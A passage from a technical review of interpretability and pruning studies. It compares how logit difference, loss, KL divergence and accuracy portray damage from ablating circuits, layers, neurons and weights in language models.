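| One direction in MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Direction that most shifts later heads' attention between the names | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream, chosen to flip answers | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The two measures rank these patches and the six others in the study in the same order, apart from ties at zero, but space them differently. The second patch removes almost half the network's preference, yet it flips so few answers that it looks nearly useless on that measure. Makelov and colleagues therefore prefer the continuous measure, and argue that three components of this strength would reliably change the prediction. That holds if the effects add up, which they would still have to test.

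The paper treats a decrease in logit difference of more than 100% as a sign that the patch flips most answers, but the patch in the third row of its table has an average decrease of 111.5% and flips only 45.1% of answers. A few prompts with a small original logit difference can produce huge ratios and raise the average, and some patched runs may have favoured a third token.

The second patch also shows that logit difference, the continuous score, can measure an effect correctly without revealing how the undamaged network does the task. Part of the direction in MLP layer 8 cannot influence the network's output, because the layer's final matrix maps it to zero. If the direction really carried the information, removing this inert part should make no difference, but it reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch switched on a normally dormant pathway.

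### Accuracy, loss and the replacement value

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) made the comparison closest to an ordinary ablation curve in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They ablated randomly chosen attention neurons in steps of 10% until none were left, in networks including OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B, and measured next-token accuracy and loss on 100,000 tokens of varied text. They repeated each curve with several replacement values: zero, the neuron's mean, its most common value, and the values it takes on random characters, random tokens or generated text.

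Before ablation, Mistral had 60.1% accuracy and a loss of 1.89 nats. The last two columns below, calculated from the reported figures, give the average change per step between 50% and 90% ablation divided by the average change per step over the first 50%. A value of 1 means a straight line, and higher values mean a later, steeper decline.

| Replacement value | Accuracy at 50% and 90% ablated | Loss at 50% and 90% ablated | Steepening, accuracy | Steepening, loss |
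|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 51.3%, 11.7% | 2.35, 6.45 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| Mean | 49.7%, 10.8% | 2.43, 6.87 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| Zero | 48.0%, 9.5% | 2.49, 6.75 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Random characters | 27.0%, 1.0% | 4.52, 12.71 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Random tokens | 26.1%, 7.4% | 4.71, 7.25 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Generated text | 17.9%, 4.1% | 5.88, 10.80 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Loss steepens more than accuracy in every row, so switching to a continuous score makes these curves look more abrupt. Accuracy can't fall below zero, which flattens the end of its curve, while loss has no upper limit. Giving all of Mistral's 32,000 tokens the same probability would produce a loss of 10.4, and the network's loss was higher than that at 90% ablation with random characters.

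The replacement value matters even more than the score. Mistral seems to tolerate the loss of half its attention neurons and then deteriorate quickly when they are replaced with a constant value, but both scores change at a fairly even rate when the replacements come from random tokens. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that any ablation removes information, but a poorly chosen replacement also adds noise that pushes later layers into unfamiliar states. On that view, the early damage in the random-token curves comes mostly from noise, and the plateau in the constant-value curves is better evidence of how much the network can do without. Each curve has only three points, too few to tell whether any of the declines is abrupt.

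The contrast was similar in OPT-1.3B. Replacing half the neurons' values with constants raised its loss from 2.24 to between 2.93 and 3.19, while replacing them with resampled values raised it to between 4.26 and 4.89. Random tokens did slightly less damage than random characters by accuracy (27.5% against 26.0%) but more by loss (4.89 against 4.53).

### Faithfulness depends on how researchers compute it

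Many interpretability researchers look for circuits, small sets of components and connections that perform a task. They test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the full network's behaviour remains. They call this share faithfulness, and usually measure behaviour by logit difference.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-evaluated a well-known circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, for which the original researchers had reported a faithfulness of 87%. Those researchers had averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing. The alternative is to divide for each prompt and then average:

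$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{LD}_{\text{full}}]} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{full}}}\right].$$

The second method, which divides before averaging, gave substantially higher percentages from the same runs. For example, suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.2, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.8. Averaging first gives 3.8/4.2, or 90%. Dividing first gives 75% and 400%, which average 238%.

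Changing the ablation method also changed the score. Removing individual connections between components, instead of whole components, raised faithfulness, in one version to a median well above 100%. Using resampled values instead of mean values lowered it, as did ablating at every token position instead of only those the circuit leaves out. Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no correct choice, because the ablation helps define the task. They demonstrate this with a tiny transformer built by hand to compute the proportion of x's so far in a string. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input, so the connection seems necessary under zero ablation but unnecessary under resampling.

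They also found prompts on which the IOI circuit recovered tens of thousands of per cent of the logit difference. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces such outliers mostly to division by a number close to zero. Its measure is unfaithfulness, the distance of faithfulness from 1. The denominator is the change in the full network's score between the corrupted and clean prompts, and extreme values came mainly from prompts on which this change was tiny. The gap between circuit and network, before division, tended to be smaller on those prompts.

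A near-zero denominator can affect the shape of a curve as well as its height. On one prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections and around 80 for a larger one. Although the score is continuous in the logits, a plot of it would still show a large jump because the denominator is close to zero. Averaging before dividing, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does, prevents single prompts from having this effect, but it also hides the prompts on which a circuit fails.

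### Scores above 100%, and what KL divergence changes

Faithfulness can exceed 100% because a circuit can outperform the network it came from. If the researcher leaves out heads that work against the right answer, the logit difference rises. A circuit that lacks half the helpful components and all of the harmful ones might score 100%.

KL divergence closes this loophole because it compares the full output distributions of the intact and damaged networks, so any change raises it above zero, whether it helps or harms the right answer. Suppose the intact network gives the right one of two answers a probability of 90%. An ablation that lowers this to 70% produces a divergence of 0.12 nats, and one that raises it to 99% produces 0.14. A rising KL curve therefore shows that the network's behaviour is changing, but not whether the network is getting worse at the task. It also reflects changes unrelated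 to the task, such as a shift in probability between two wrong answers.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports both accuracy and KL divergence for circuits on four tasks, after further training that concentrates each task in fewer components. On subject-verb agreement, the typical circuit was slightly more accurate than the original network (77.7% against 76.4%), but its KL divergence was the highest of the four tasks, at 0.25 nats. On IOI, circuits were slightly less accurate than the original (97.8% against 99.6%), but their divergence was only 0.05 nats. Judged by accuracy alone, the agreement circuits would look like the better match. The comparison is a little uneven because divergence is measured against the retrained network and accuracy against the original one.

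KL divergence can also fail numerically. Wu and colleagues found that it became infinite for Pythia-160M because the computer rounded some very small token probabilities to zero. Computing it from log-probabilities should avoid this, but an experimenter who uses the rounded probabilities could mistake a rounding error for a collapse.

### Adding up faithfulness over circuit sizes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tried to make these evaluations comparable. They fix the prompts and the replacement values, and define faithfulness for a circuit $C$ as

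$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything ablated. Zero means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated network, and 1 that it matches the full one. They measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two numbers:

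$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|dk,$$

where $C_k$ is a circuit containing a share $k$ of the connections. The first, the circuit performance ratio, rewards components that help with the task. The second, the circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the full network's behaviour, so lower is better. A circuit method whose faithfulness was 1.2 at every size would have an excellent CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2.

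These summaries discard the shape of the curve. A faithfulness curve that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and one that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway along both have a CPR and a CMD of 0.5 when the areas are computed exactly. The benchmark also smooths out abrupt changes among large circuits, because it measures nothing between 50% and 100% of the connections and joins the two points with a straight line. A method that recovered nothing until every connection was in place would have a CMD of about 0.75. Randomly chosen circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, which suggests that they recovered very little even with half the connections intact, though the area alone isn't enough to confirm this.

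Researchers have kept using MIB's scores, including in a 2025 shared task, but work from 2026 has exposed their limits. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares its own circuit-finding method with Matryoshka Attribution. On the paper's tasks, Matryoshka Attribution had the highest CPR for faithfulness and also the worst CMD. On MIB itself, most of its CPR lead came from the area above 1, where circuits outperform the full network. The paper is not a neutral source, because it also proposes another summary score on which its own method does well. But anyone can easily repeat its check of splitting the area at 1.

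A more basic problem is that the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found such cases among circuits of the same size discovered by the same method, and how often they occurred depended on the ablation used for evaluation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, addresses this instability by evaluating each circuit in six ways, including how well the discovery method reproduces it on resampled data.

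MIB's results are also relevant to whether separate effects add up. One of its methods measures the exact effect of patching each connection separately and keeps the connections with the largest effects. On the IOI task, this worked very well for GPT-2 Small (a CMD of 0.02) but poorly for Qwen2.5-0.5B (0.49), where methods that only approximate the same effects scored between 0.01 and 0.18. Mueller and colleagues ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that separate effects may not predict the effect of patching many connections at once. Zhang and Nanda had found a similar discrepancy in GPT-2 XL, where patching several neighbouring MLP layers together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects. The excess appeared across their scores and corruption methods, so the curvature of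 probability can't fully explain it.

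## Layer-removal experiments

The clearest case of accuracy and loss disagreeing along an ablation curve comes from removing whole layers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, cut larger and larger blocks of neighbouring layers out of seven language models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they measured how far each candidate block turned the residual stream:

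$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{x^{(\ell)}\cdot x^{(\ell+n)}}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}\right),$$

where $x^{(\ell)}$ is the vector entering layer $\ell$ at the last token of a text. They removed the block with the smallest average distance and joined up the layers on either side. They tested each damaged network as it was and again after healing, which consisted of 5,000 further training steps on C4, a large collection of web text.

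As layers were removed, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat and then fell sharply to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The fall came when about 45–55% of layers had been removed from the Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral 7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models. Healing raised the scores a little and delayed the fall slightly. After healing, loss on unseen C4 text rose slowly and roughly linearly, even at the points where MMLU accuracy had collapsed. Gromov and colleagues note that this fits Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that a jump in one metric may not appear in another.

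Before healing, though, the loss also rose sharply at about the same points where accuracy fell, reaching roughly the level of choosing tokens at random. Because loss is a continuous score, the cut-off in accuracy can't be the whole explanation for the abruptness.

The healed curves also look flatter than they would in nats because the plots divide the loss by $\log V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size, so that random guessing gives a loss of 1. For Llama-2, $\log V$ is 10.4 nats, so a rise of 0.05 on that axis is about half a nat, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.7.

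### Two changes at once

The healed comparison changes the test data as well as the score:

| | MMLU questions | C4 web text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | falls abruptly to chance | not measured |
| Log-probability or loss | not measured | rises slowly |

The contrast between the sudden collapse in MMLU accuracy and the smoother change in C4 loss could arise because accuracy applies a cut-off to each answer, or because the healed network loses something that exam questions need and most web text doesn't. In the second case, the failure would be real and sudden, but averaging the loss over C4 would dilute it. A steady decline in log-probabilities or logit margins on the MMLU questions through the point of collapse would support the first explanation, while a sudden drop would support the second. Next-token accuracy on C4 would complete the comparison, but it would be less informative about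 the exam.

Two of the paper's other results suggest that the test data matter a good deal. In one, Llama-2-70B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, began to fall as soon as any layers were removed, while its accuracy on MMLU stayed flat until many layers were gone. Both are four-option tests with thresholded scores, so thresholding alone doesn't produce a plateau.

The other result comes from varying the rank, a setting that determines how many added weights the healing trains. The healing trained only this small set of weights. In Mistral 7B, a lower rank generally gave better MMLU accuracy but worse C4 loss. Gromov and colleagues suspect that a higher rank lets the network overfit to C4. Because the same adjustment can improve MMLU accuracy and worsen C4 loss, C4 loss is a poor stand-in for the missing MMLU loss.

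MMLU accuracy settles at chance, which is 25%. If removal steadily lowered every margin, as in the hundred-question example, accuracy would keep falling towards zero. The damaged network's choices must therefore have become unrelated to the right answer. For example, a network that always picked option A would score about 25%.

### What healing does to the curve

The comparison of C4 loss before and after healing is clean because the score, test data and removed layers are the same. Healing alone turns a bend in the loss curve into a gentle slope. This is less surprising given that healing trains each damaged network to lower its loss on C4. A healed ablation curve is in this respect more like a scaling curve, and the networks at neighbouring points no longer share their remaining weights.

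Gromov and colleagues say it is an open question why the same treatment does not remove the sharp drop in MMLU accuracy. My guess is that a few hundred million tokens of web text provide a lot of practice at ordinary prediction and very little at exam questions.

Healing also makes the choice of which layers to remove matter less. Gromov and colleagues tried a simpler rule on Llama-2-70B, removing the deepest layers except the last. Without healing, accuracy decayed quickly and the loss rose steeply even after small removals. With healing, the results were close to those of the more careful method. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that with 25% of layers removed, healed networks scored about the same however the layers were chosen, and random choice was competitive. But with 50% removed, the scores were 42.2 for layers chosen by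 their effect on accuracy, 31.2 for layers chosen by similarity and 20.5 for random layers, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

A plateau after healing therefore shows only that the remaining layers can compensate for the removed ones after a little training. The intact network may still have used the removed layers. For the same reason, an experimenter looking for a shared bottleneck should plot the curve before healing.

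### Margins on the same questions

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, come closer to the missing measurement. They tested Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions and computed a continuous score on those same questions, which they call the decision margin:

$$\text{DM}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(z_{i,c} - \max_{j\neq c} z_{i,j}\Big).$$

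This is the average logit margin, except that $j$ covers only the listed options and not the whole vocabulary. They computed it at every layer $l$ by applying the network's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at that layer.

In the intact networks, the decision margin was negative through the early layers and jumped above zero at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Shi and colleagues call the layers before this transition the silent phase and those after it the decisive phase. They then removed layers one at a time, each time choosing the layer that changed the residual stream least. They argue that removing decisive layers does little harm, but that the network collapses once removal reaches the silent phase because the remaining layers can't bring the margin above zero.

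The two Llama models fit this well. Both had collapsed with 37.5% of layers removed, the first step at which the procedure removed a layer from before the transition. Qwen3-4B fits less well because its fourth removal was layer 2, deep in the silent phase, and the paper classifies the resulting network as not collapsed.

Across pairings of model and test, the transition layer had a correlation of −0.96 with the share of layers a network could lose before collapsing. This correlation comes from only three models, and two of them have transitions one layer apart, so the points form two clusters. Any other difference between Qwen3-4B and the Llama models could produce a correlation nearly as strong.

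The order of removal also affects how many layers can be removed before accuracy collapses. Removing only layers 17 and 18 from Llama3-8B, 6% of the network, cut its accuracy on ARC-Challenge to 55.0%. It scored 72.3% without layer 17 alone and 81.7% without layer 18 alone. Unless the intact model scores above 98.9%, the joint loss is larger than the sum of the two separate losses, although scoring each answer as simply right or wrong could produce such an excess even if the effects on the margins were additive. The step-by-step procedure kept layer 17 until the twelfth removal, so the collapse came late. The procedure also restarted from a different set of layers whenever accuracy dropped too fast, which tends to lengthen the plateau. Between the seventh and eighth removals from Llama3-8B, it restored three layers and removed four others.

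Shi and colleagues describe the region around the transition as a structural bottleneck, but their results suggest that removing layers there harms performance on some tests more than others. With layers 17 and 18 missing, Llama3-8B scored 37.6% on HellaSwag and 41.4% on MMLU, but 77.1% on PIQA and 78.0% on BoolQ, close to its scores with only layer 19 missing (79.9% and 81.0%). PIQA and BoolQ offer two options per question, while the tests with the largest drops offer four, so the damage may lie partly in how the network handles a list of options.

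### What a margin of zero means

Zero is a threshold that the decision margin would cross at some layer even if it rose by the same amount at every layer. The crossing alone is therefore not evidence of an abrupt change, which has to be judged by the size of the jump in the margin.

Guessing among four options gives an average margin below zero, because the right option's logit is compared with the highest of the other three. If the four logits were independent random numbers with the same spread, accuracy would be 25% and the average margin about −0.85 standard deviations. An average margin slightly below zero can therefore go with accuracy well above chance. Shi and colleagues report that removing layers 17 and 18 pushed the margin below zero, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge was still more than twice chance.

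A preference for one option can also change the average margin. Suppose a network adds 2 logits to whichever option is right, but adds 6 to option A on every question. It always answers A, so its accuracy is 25% and its average margin is −1. If the preference for A shrinks from 6 logits to 1, accuracy jumps to 100% and the average margin rises to 1.5, although the network's knowledge of the answers hasn't changed.

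Something similar may happen in the silent phase. Shi and colleagues found that in roughly the first 13 layers of Llama3-8B, one option dominated the predictions regardless of the question, and that heavily pruned networks stayed in that state to the end. Subtracting each option's average logit across questions before computing the margins would remove such a constant preference. In the example, the corrected margin is 2 on every question, before and after the change.

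Averaging over questions can blur a jump, as it does when skills are lost one at a time, but it can also create one. If a tenth of the questions gained 20 logits at one layer and the rest gained nothing, the average would jump by 2 logits. Margins for individual questions would show whether averaging had blurred a jump or created one.

### Depth is not the amount removed

A jump from one layer to the next in an intact network also differs from a jump as layers are removed. For example, layers 10 to 17 might each add a little evidence about the answer in a form the unembedding can't decode, and layer 18 might then translate the total into option logits. The margin would jump at layer 18, yet removing layers 10 to 17 one by one could lower the final margin steadily. Conversely, a network might build its margin evenly across depth and still fail suddenly as layers are removed.

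The more relevant curve plots the margin at the final layer against the number of layers removed. Shi and colleagues describe this margin, for Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B, as falling monotonically until it turns negative and stays negative. That description fits both a steady decline through zero and a sudden drop. Comparing the change in margin at the step where accuracy collapsed with the changes at earlier steps would distinguish the two.

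Fine-tuning partly restored the transition in Llama3-8B with 37.5% of layers removed. With 40.6% and 43.8% removed, it improved the margin but didn't raise it above zero. Shi and colleagues infer that training can't rebuild a structure that is gone. But the margin would also stop getting above zero at some point if training recovered gradually less as more layers were removed.

### Hidden states that stay similar

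Shi and colleagues also compared the internal vectors of intact and damaged networks using CKA, a similarity measure that is high when two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs in the same pattern. With half its layers removed, Llama3-8B's performance on ARC-Challenge had collapsed. The vectors at the damaged network's last layer, averaged over the tokens of each question, still most resembled those at layer 24 of the intact network, but at the token where the network gives its answer, they most resembled those at layer 9.

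The contrast is good evidence against measuring damage by overall similarity, because averaging over tokens hid a large change at the answer token. Similarity at the answer token can also mislead. It stayed high for Llama2-7B on HellaSwag, but the intact network was already at chance on that task, so the pruned network resembled one that couldn't do it.

Similarity scores are insensitive for a mathematical reason too. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* derives an approximation for a small change $\Delta z$ to a vector of logits $z$:

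$$1-\cos(z, z+\Delta z) \approx \frac{\lVert\Delta z_\perp\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert^2},$$

where $\Delta z_\perp$ is the part of the change perpendicular to $z$. Take a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens whose logits have a typical size of 2. Lowering the right answer's logit by 5 would reverse most decisions, but the cosine similarity would still be about 0.9999. Cosine similarity is continuous, but it is nearly blind to the few logits that decide an answer.

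### Generated answers

Most of these experiments have a network rank a few given options. Recent work on generated answers finds damage after far fewer layers are removed. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored answers to the same MMLU questions in three ways. When they compared the likelihoods of the options or of their continuations, only the loss of the earliest layers did much harm. When the networks had to generate an answer, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially. The questions and removed layers were the same, so the difference must come from how the experimenters obtained and scored the answers.

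*Demystifying When Pruning Works* offers an explanation. In its multiple-choice prompts, the option letters were usually not among the network's most probable tokens. Their order can survive even when the top of the distribution, from which the network generates text, has changed completely. The paper's results for Mistral-7B-Instruct show how far apart the two kinds of test can get:

| Removed | MMLU (options ranked) | GSM8K (maths answers generated) |
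|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.1% | 48.4% |
| 8 attention layers | 62.0% | 36.2% |
| 8 MLP layers | 59.1% | 0.0% |

A decision margin restricted to the listed options has the same limitation, since it can stay positive in a network that no longer writes sensible text. Pruning individual weights has a similar effect. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *The Benchmark Illusion* that when a pruned network could still pick an answer but not produce it, the answer's first token had typically dropped to third or fourth place.

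Answer length has an extreme effect when solutions run to thousands of tokens. If a network makes an unrecoverable error on one token in 10,000, 61% of its 5,000-token solutions will be free of such errors. At one in 1,000, 0.7% will be. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-8B's MMLU score declined gradually as layers were removed, while its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that need thousands of tokens of reasoning, was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone. The paper describes the AIME score as collapsing after a single removal. In its tests with a fixed limit on reasoning length, however, the network still solved 47.8% of the problems after losing one layer, averaged over three removal methods, and the score collapsed after two or three were removed.

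The failures were often loops, in which the model kept repeating the same passage. When Wang and colleagues removed the two layers of Qwen3-8B that changed the residual stream least, the share of outputs that looped rose from 10% to 100%. It stayed at 10% when they merged layers instead. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the loops but did not restore the lost accuracy, so repetition was not the only problem.

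Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested whether errors building up over many tokens explain the damage from removing layers. They gave networks sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, whose answers are a single digit. Removing a quarter of the layers from Qwen2.5-7B cut its accuracy from 96% to 37%, and healing raised it only to 74%. Errors can't build up over a one-token answer, so the network had lost some of its ability to calculate.

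They also scored 200 of these sums by both log-probability and accuracy after removing single layers from Llama-3.1-8B. Both scores dropped substantially when the removed layer was near the middle. Because the questions, network and ablation were the same for both scores, the drop in log-probability, a continuous score, confirms the damage that accuracy shows. Repeating the measurement as more and more layers are removed would provide the comparison that the MMLU and C4 curves can't.

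Generating text does not always make accuracy decline earlier. When Gromov and colleagues had Llama-2-70B write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, accuracy again stayed fairly flat before falling, although it started at about 43% instead of 69%. On GSM8K, the same network's accuracy declined from the first layer removal. They conclude that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. Output length can't explain the difference by itself, but the two tests also differ in how many wrong answers are possible, so a guess is right a quarter of the time on MMLU and almost never on GSM8K.

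Retraining a model after removing layers, known as healing, doesn't close the gap between multiple-choice and generative performance either. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's layers and retrained the model on answers from the intact version. It kept nearly 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tests that required it to generate answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, ten times as much retraining data raised the share of GSM8K performance it kept from 33% to 54%. The average over four generative tasks rose only from 46.8% to 48.0%, because scores on summarisation and one of the coding tests fell. Plotting only that average after healing would have hidden both the recovery in mathematics and the losses on other tasks.

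## Neuron and weight removal: jumps in continuous measures

Removing a whole layer is a large change, so a steep fall in the score may only reflect the size of that change. Some researchers have instead removed individual neurons or weights and measured the damage with continuous scores, and a few of their curves still change abruptly.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of neurons whose removal severely degrades a language model. They added strong random noise to the encoding of a 30-token text, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, and set the top-ranked neurons to zero one at a time until perplexity on the text had risen tenfold. Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this rise took between 3 and 45 neurons. Most of them were in the down-projection, the matrix through which an MLP layer adds its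 output to the residual stream.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B needed three. The table shows the probability it gave "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, with log-odds calculated from the reported probabilities:

| Neurons masked | Probability of "Paris" | Log-odds | Rank of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.738 | +1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.457 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.000005 | −12.2 | 30,698 |

Removing the second neuron lowered the log-odds by 1.2, and removing the third lowered them by 12.0. Log-odds do not saturate, so neither the cut-off in accuracy nor the S-curve of probability can have produced this tenfold difference.

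### How well the jump stands up

Qin and colleagues call this a phase transition, a term from physics for an abrupt change in the behaviour of a system with many parts. Three data points from one question are weak evidence for a phase transition. The search also stops at the first tenfold rise in perplexity, so the collapse is attributed to whichever neuron was removed last, and the ranking fixes the order of removal in advance.

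The stopping rule matters little for this model, since the search returned the same three neurons whether the threshold was a 6.3-fold or a thousandfold rise. Two neurons therefore raised the loss by less than 1.8 nats, and the third added at least 5.1. In Qwen2.5-32B, by contrast, it took 45 neurons to reach a tenfold rise, and even 1,000 did not produce a hundredfold one. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.4 to 101, which is serious damage but far less than the collapse in the DeepSeek model. The paper's claim of sharp transitions in all the models it tested is therefore too strong.

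For two smaller models, Qin and colleagues answered the objection about order by masking every subset of the four critical neurons:

| Neurons masked | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,590,000 | 387,000 |

Masking only the last neuron in the ranking raises perplexity from 17.9 to 18.1 in the smaller model and very slightly lowers it in the larger one. The four neurons can be removed in 24 orders, and in all of them the jump comes at the fourth removal. An experimenter who saw only one of those curves might have called the fourth neuron the bottleneck, even though the jump occurs whichever neuron is removed last.

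The effects are also far from additive. In Llama-3.2-1B, the four separate rises in loss sum to 0.09 nats, while the joint rise is 11.4. Saturation can produce such a gap when a network's initial predictions are nearly certain, but here the average loss starts at 2.9 nats, many predictions are uncertain, and loss responds readily to the logits. If the last neuron lowered the log-odds by the same amount whether or not the others were present, that amount would have to average at least 11, because loss never rises by more than the log-odds fall. Removing it alone would then have done obvious harm, which it did not, so the four neurons must interact inside the network.

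The steps may still be too coarse to show the shape of the fall. Qin and colleagues also multiplied the critical neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 1, which gives a finer curve, as well as by factors outside that range:

| Factor | Perplexity, Llama-3.3-70B (7 neurons) | Perplexity, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (3 neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 0.8 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
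| 0.3 | 2,194 | 11,940 |
| 0 | 3,850,000 | 21,948 |
| −1 | 26 | 126 |

Halving the activations adds 0.1 to 0.2 nats. Reducing them further, from 0.5 to 0.3 of their original size, adds 5.9 nats in the Llama model and 7.1 in the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek curve then levels off, with only 0.6 nats more added by the remaining reduction to zero. The Llama curve keeps rising by about 2.5 nats for each further reduction of 0.1, close to the 2.9 nats per 0.1 between 0.5 and 0.3, so it bends sharply but shows no sign of leveling off. Any discontinuity would have to be between 0.5 and 0.3, where neither model was measured. The evidence therefore supports a real, steep change in a continuous score, but not yet a phase transition in the physicists' sense.

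### Perplexities above uniform guessing

The highest perplexity in the paper is $6\times10^{21}$, for Gemma-7B with three neurons masked. The abstract attributes a rise of 20 orders of magnitude to a 72-billion-parameter model, but that model's perplexity reached only about 22,000. Uniform guessing over Gemma's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 256,000, or a loss of 12.5 nats, whereas the masked network's loss was 50.2 nats.

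The extra 37.7 nats measure how strongly the network favours wrong tokens. For logits $z$, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and correct token $c$,

$$\max_v z_v - z_c \;\le\; \text{loss} \;\le\; \max_v z_v - z_c + \log V,$$

so the correct token's logit must have been at least 37.7 below the top logit on average. Dividing every logit by a large constant would bring the loss down to about 12.5 nats without adding any knowledge of the text. A jump from 10 to $10^{21}$ therefore need not mean that more knowledge was lost than in a jump from 10 to 256,000. The cliff in Llama-3.2-1B survives this correction: three masked neurons leave its loss near 3.2 nats, and uniform guessing over its 128,000 tokens would give 11.8.

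Three models of about 70 billion parameters also scored exactly zero on seven benchmarks when their critical neurons were masked. Random guessing would have scored 25% on one of these, GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question. The models scored zero because the evaluation marks incoherent output as a failure. The score shows that they could no longer write an answer, but not whether they could still rank the options.

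Yu and colleagues found that some models have "super weights", individual weights in the down-projection whose removal multiplies perplexity by orders of magnitude. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on the four-option science test ARC-Easy fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. In the smaller OLMo-1B, a similar rise in perplexity came with a fall in accuracy to 27.0%, close to guessing. A jump in a continuous measure like perplexity can therefore be mostly invisible in a thresholded one like accuracy.

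The damage could do this by boosting a single useless token. If that token took 99.98% of the probability at every position, the loss on every other token would rise by about 8.4 nats, as much as it did in OLMo-7B, while the logit differences between the four answers would not change. The 13-point fall in accuracy means that something else went wrong too, but the boosted logit could still account for most of the rise in loss.

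In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, large vision-language models appear to fail at different points depending on which of two continuous scores is used. LLaVA-1.5-7B collapses after losing four neurons in the MLP's down-projection or five in its gate projection. Over the first four removals from the gate projection, the score for how well the text fits the picture fell from 31 to 21, while perplexity stayed stable. At the fifth, perplexity jumped from about 2 to 8,560 and the model produced only end-of-text markers. The paper treats any fit score of 15 to 22 as no better than pairing pictures with random text, so by that standard the descriptions had already failed before perplexity rose.

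In InstructBLIP, the rises of a thousandfold or more come from the down-projection. The curve that stays flat for a long stretch up to step 1,100 comes from the gate projection, where perplexity on pictures of cars rose only 38-fold, or 3.6 nats. The experimenters masked those neurons a hundred at a time, so the rise after the flat stretch may be much less steep than it looks.

### Pruning weights in small networks

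Weight pruning removes connections in far greater numbers, usually starting with the smallest. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*, make the most explicit comparison with physics. They pruned two small image classifiers in 5,000 steps, retraining after each one, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and Japanese characters (KMNIST). Performance held until only about 1% of the connections were left and then collapsed. Near the collapse they fitted

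$$A \propto (p-p_c)^{\mu},$$

where $p$ is the share of connections remaining, $p_c$ its critical value and $\mu$ the critical exponent. Physicists call $A$ the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the two phases.

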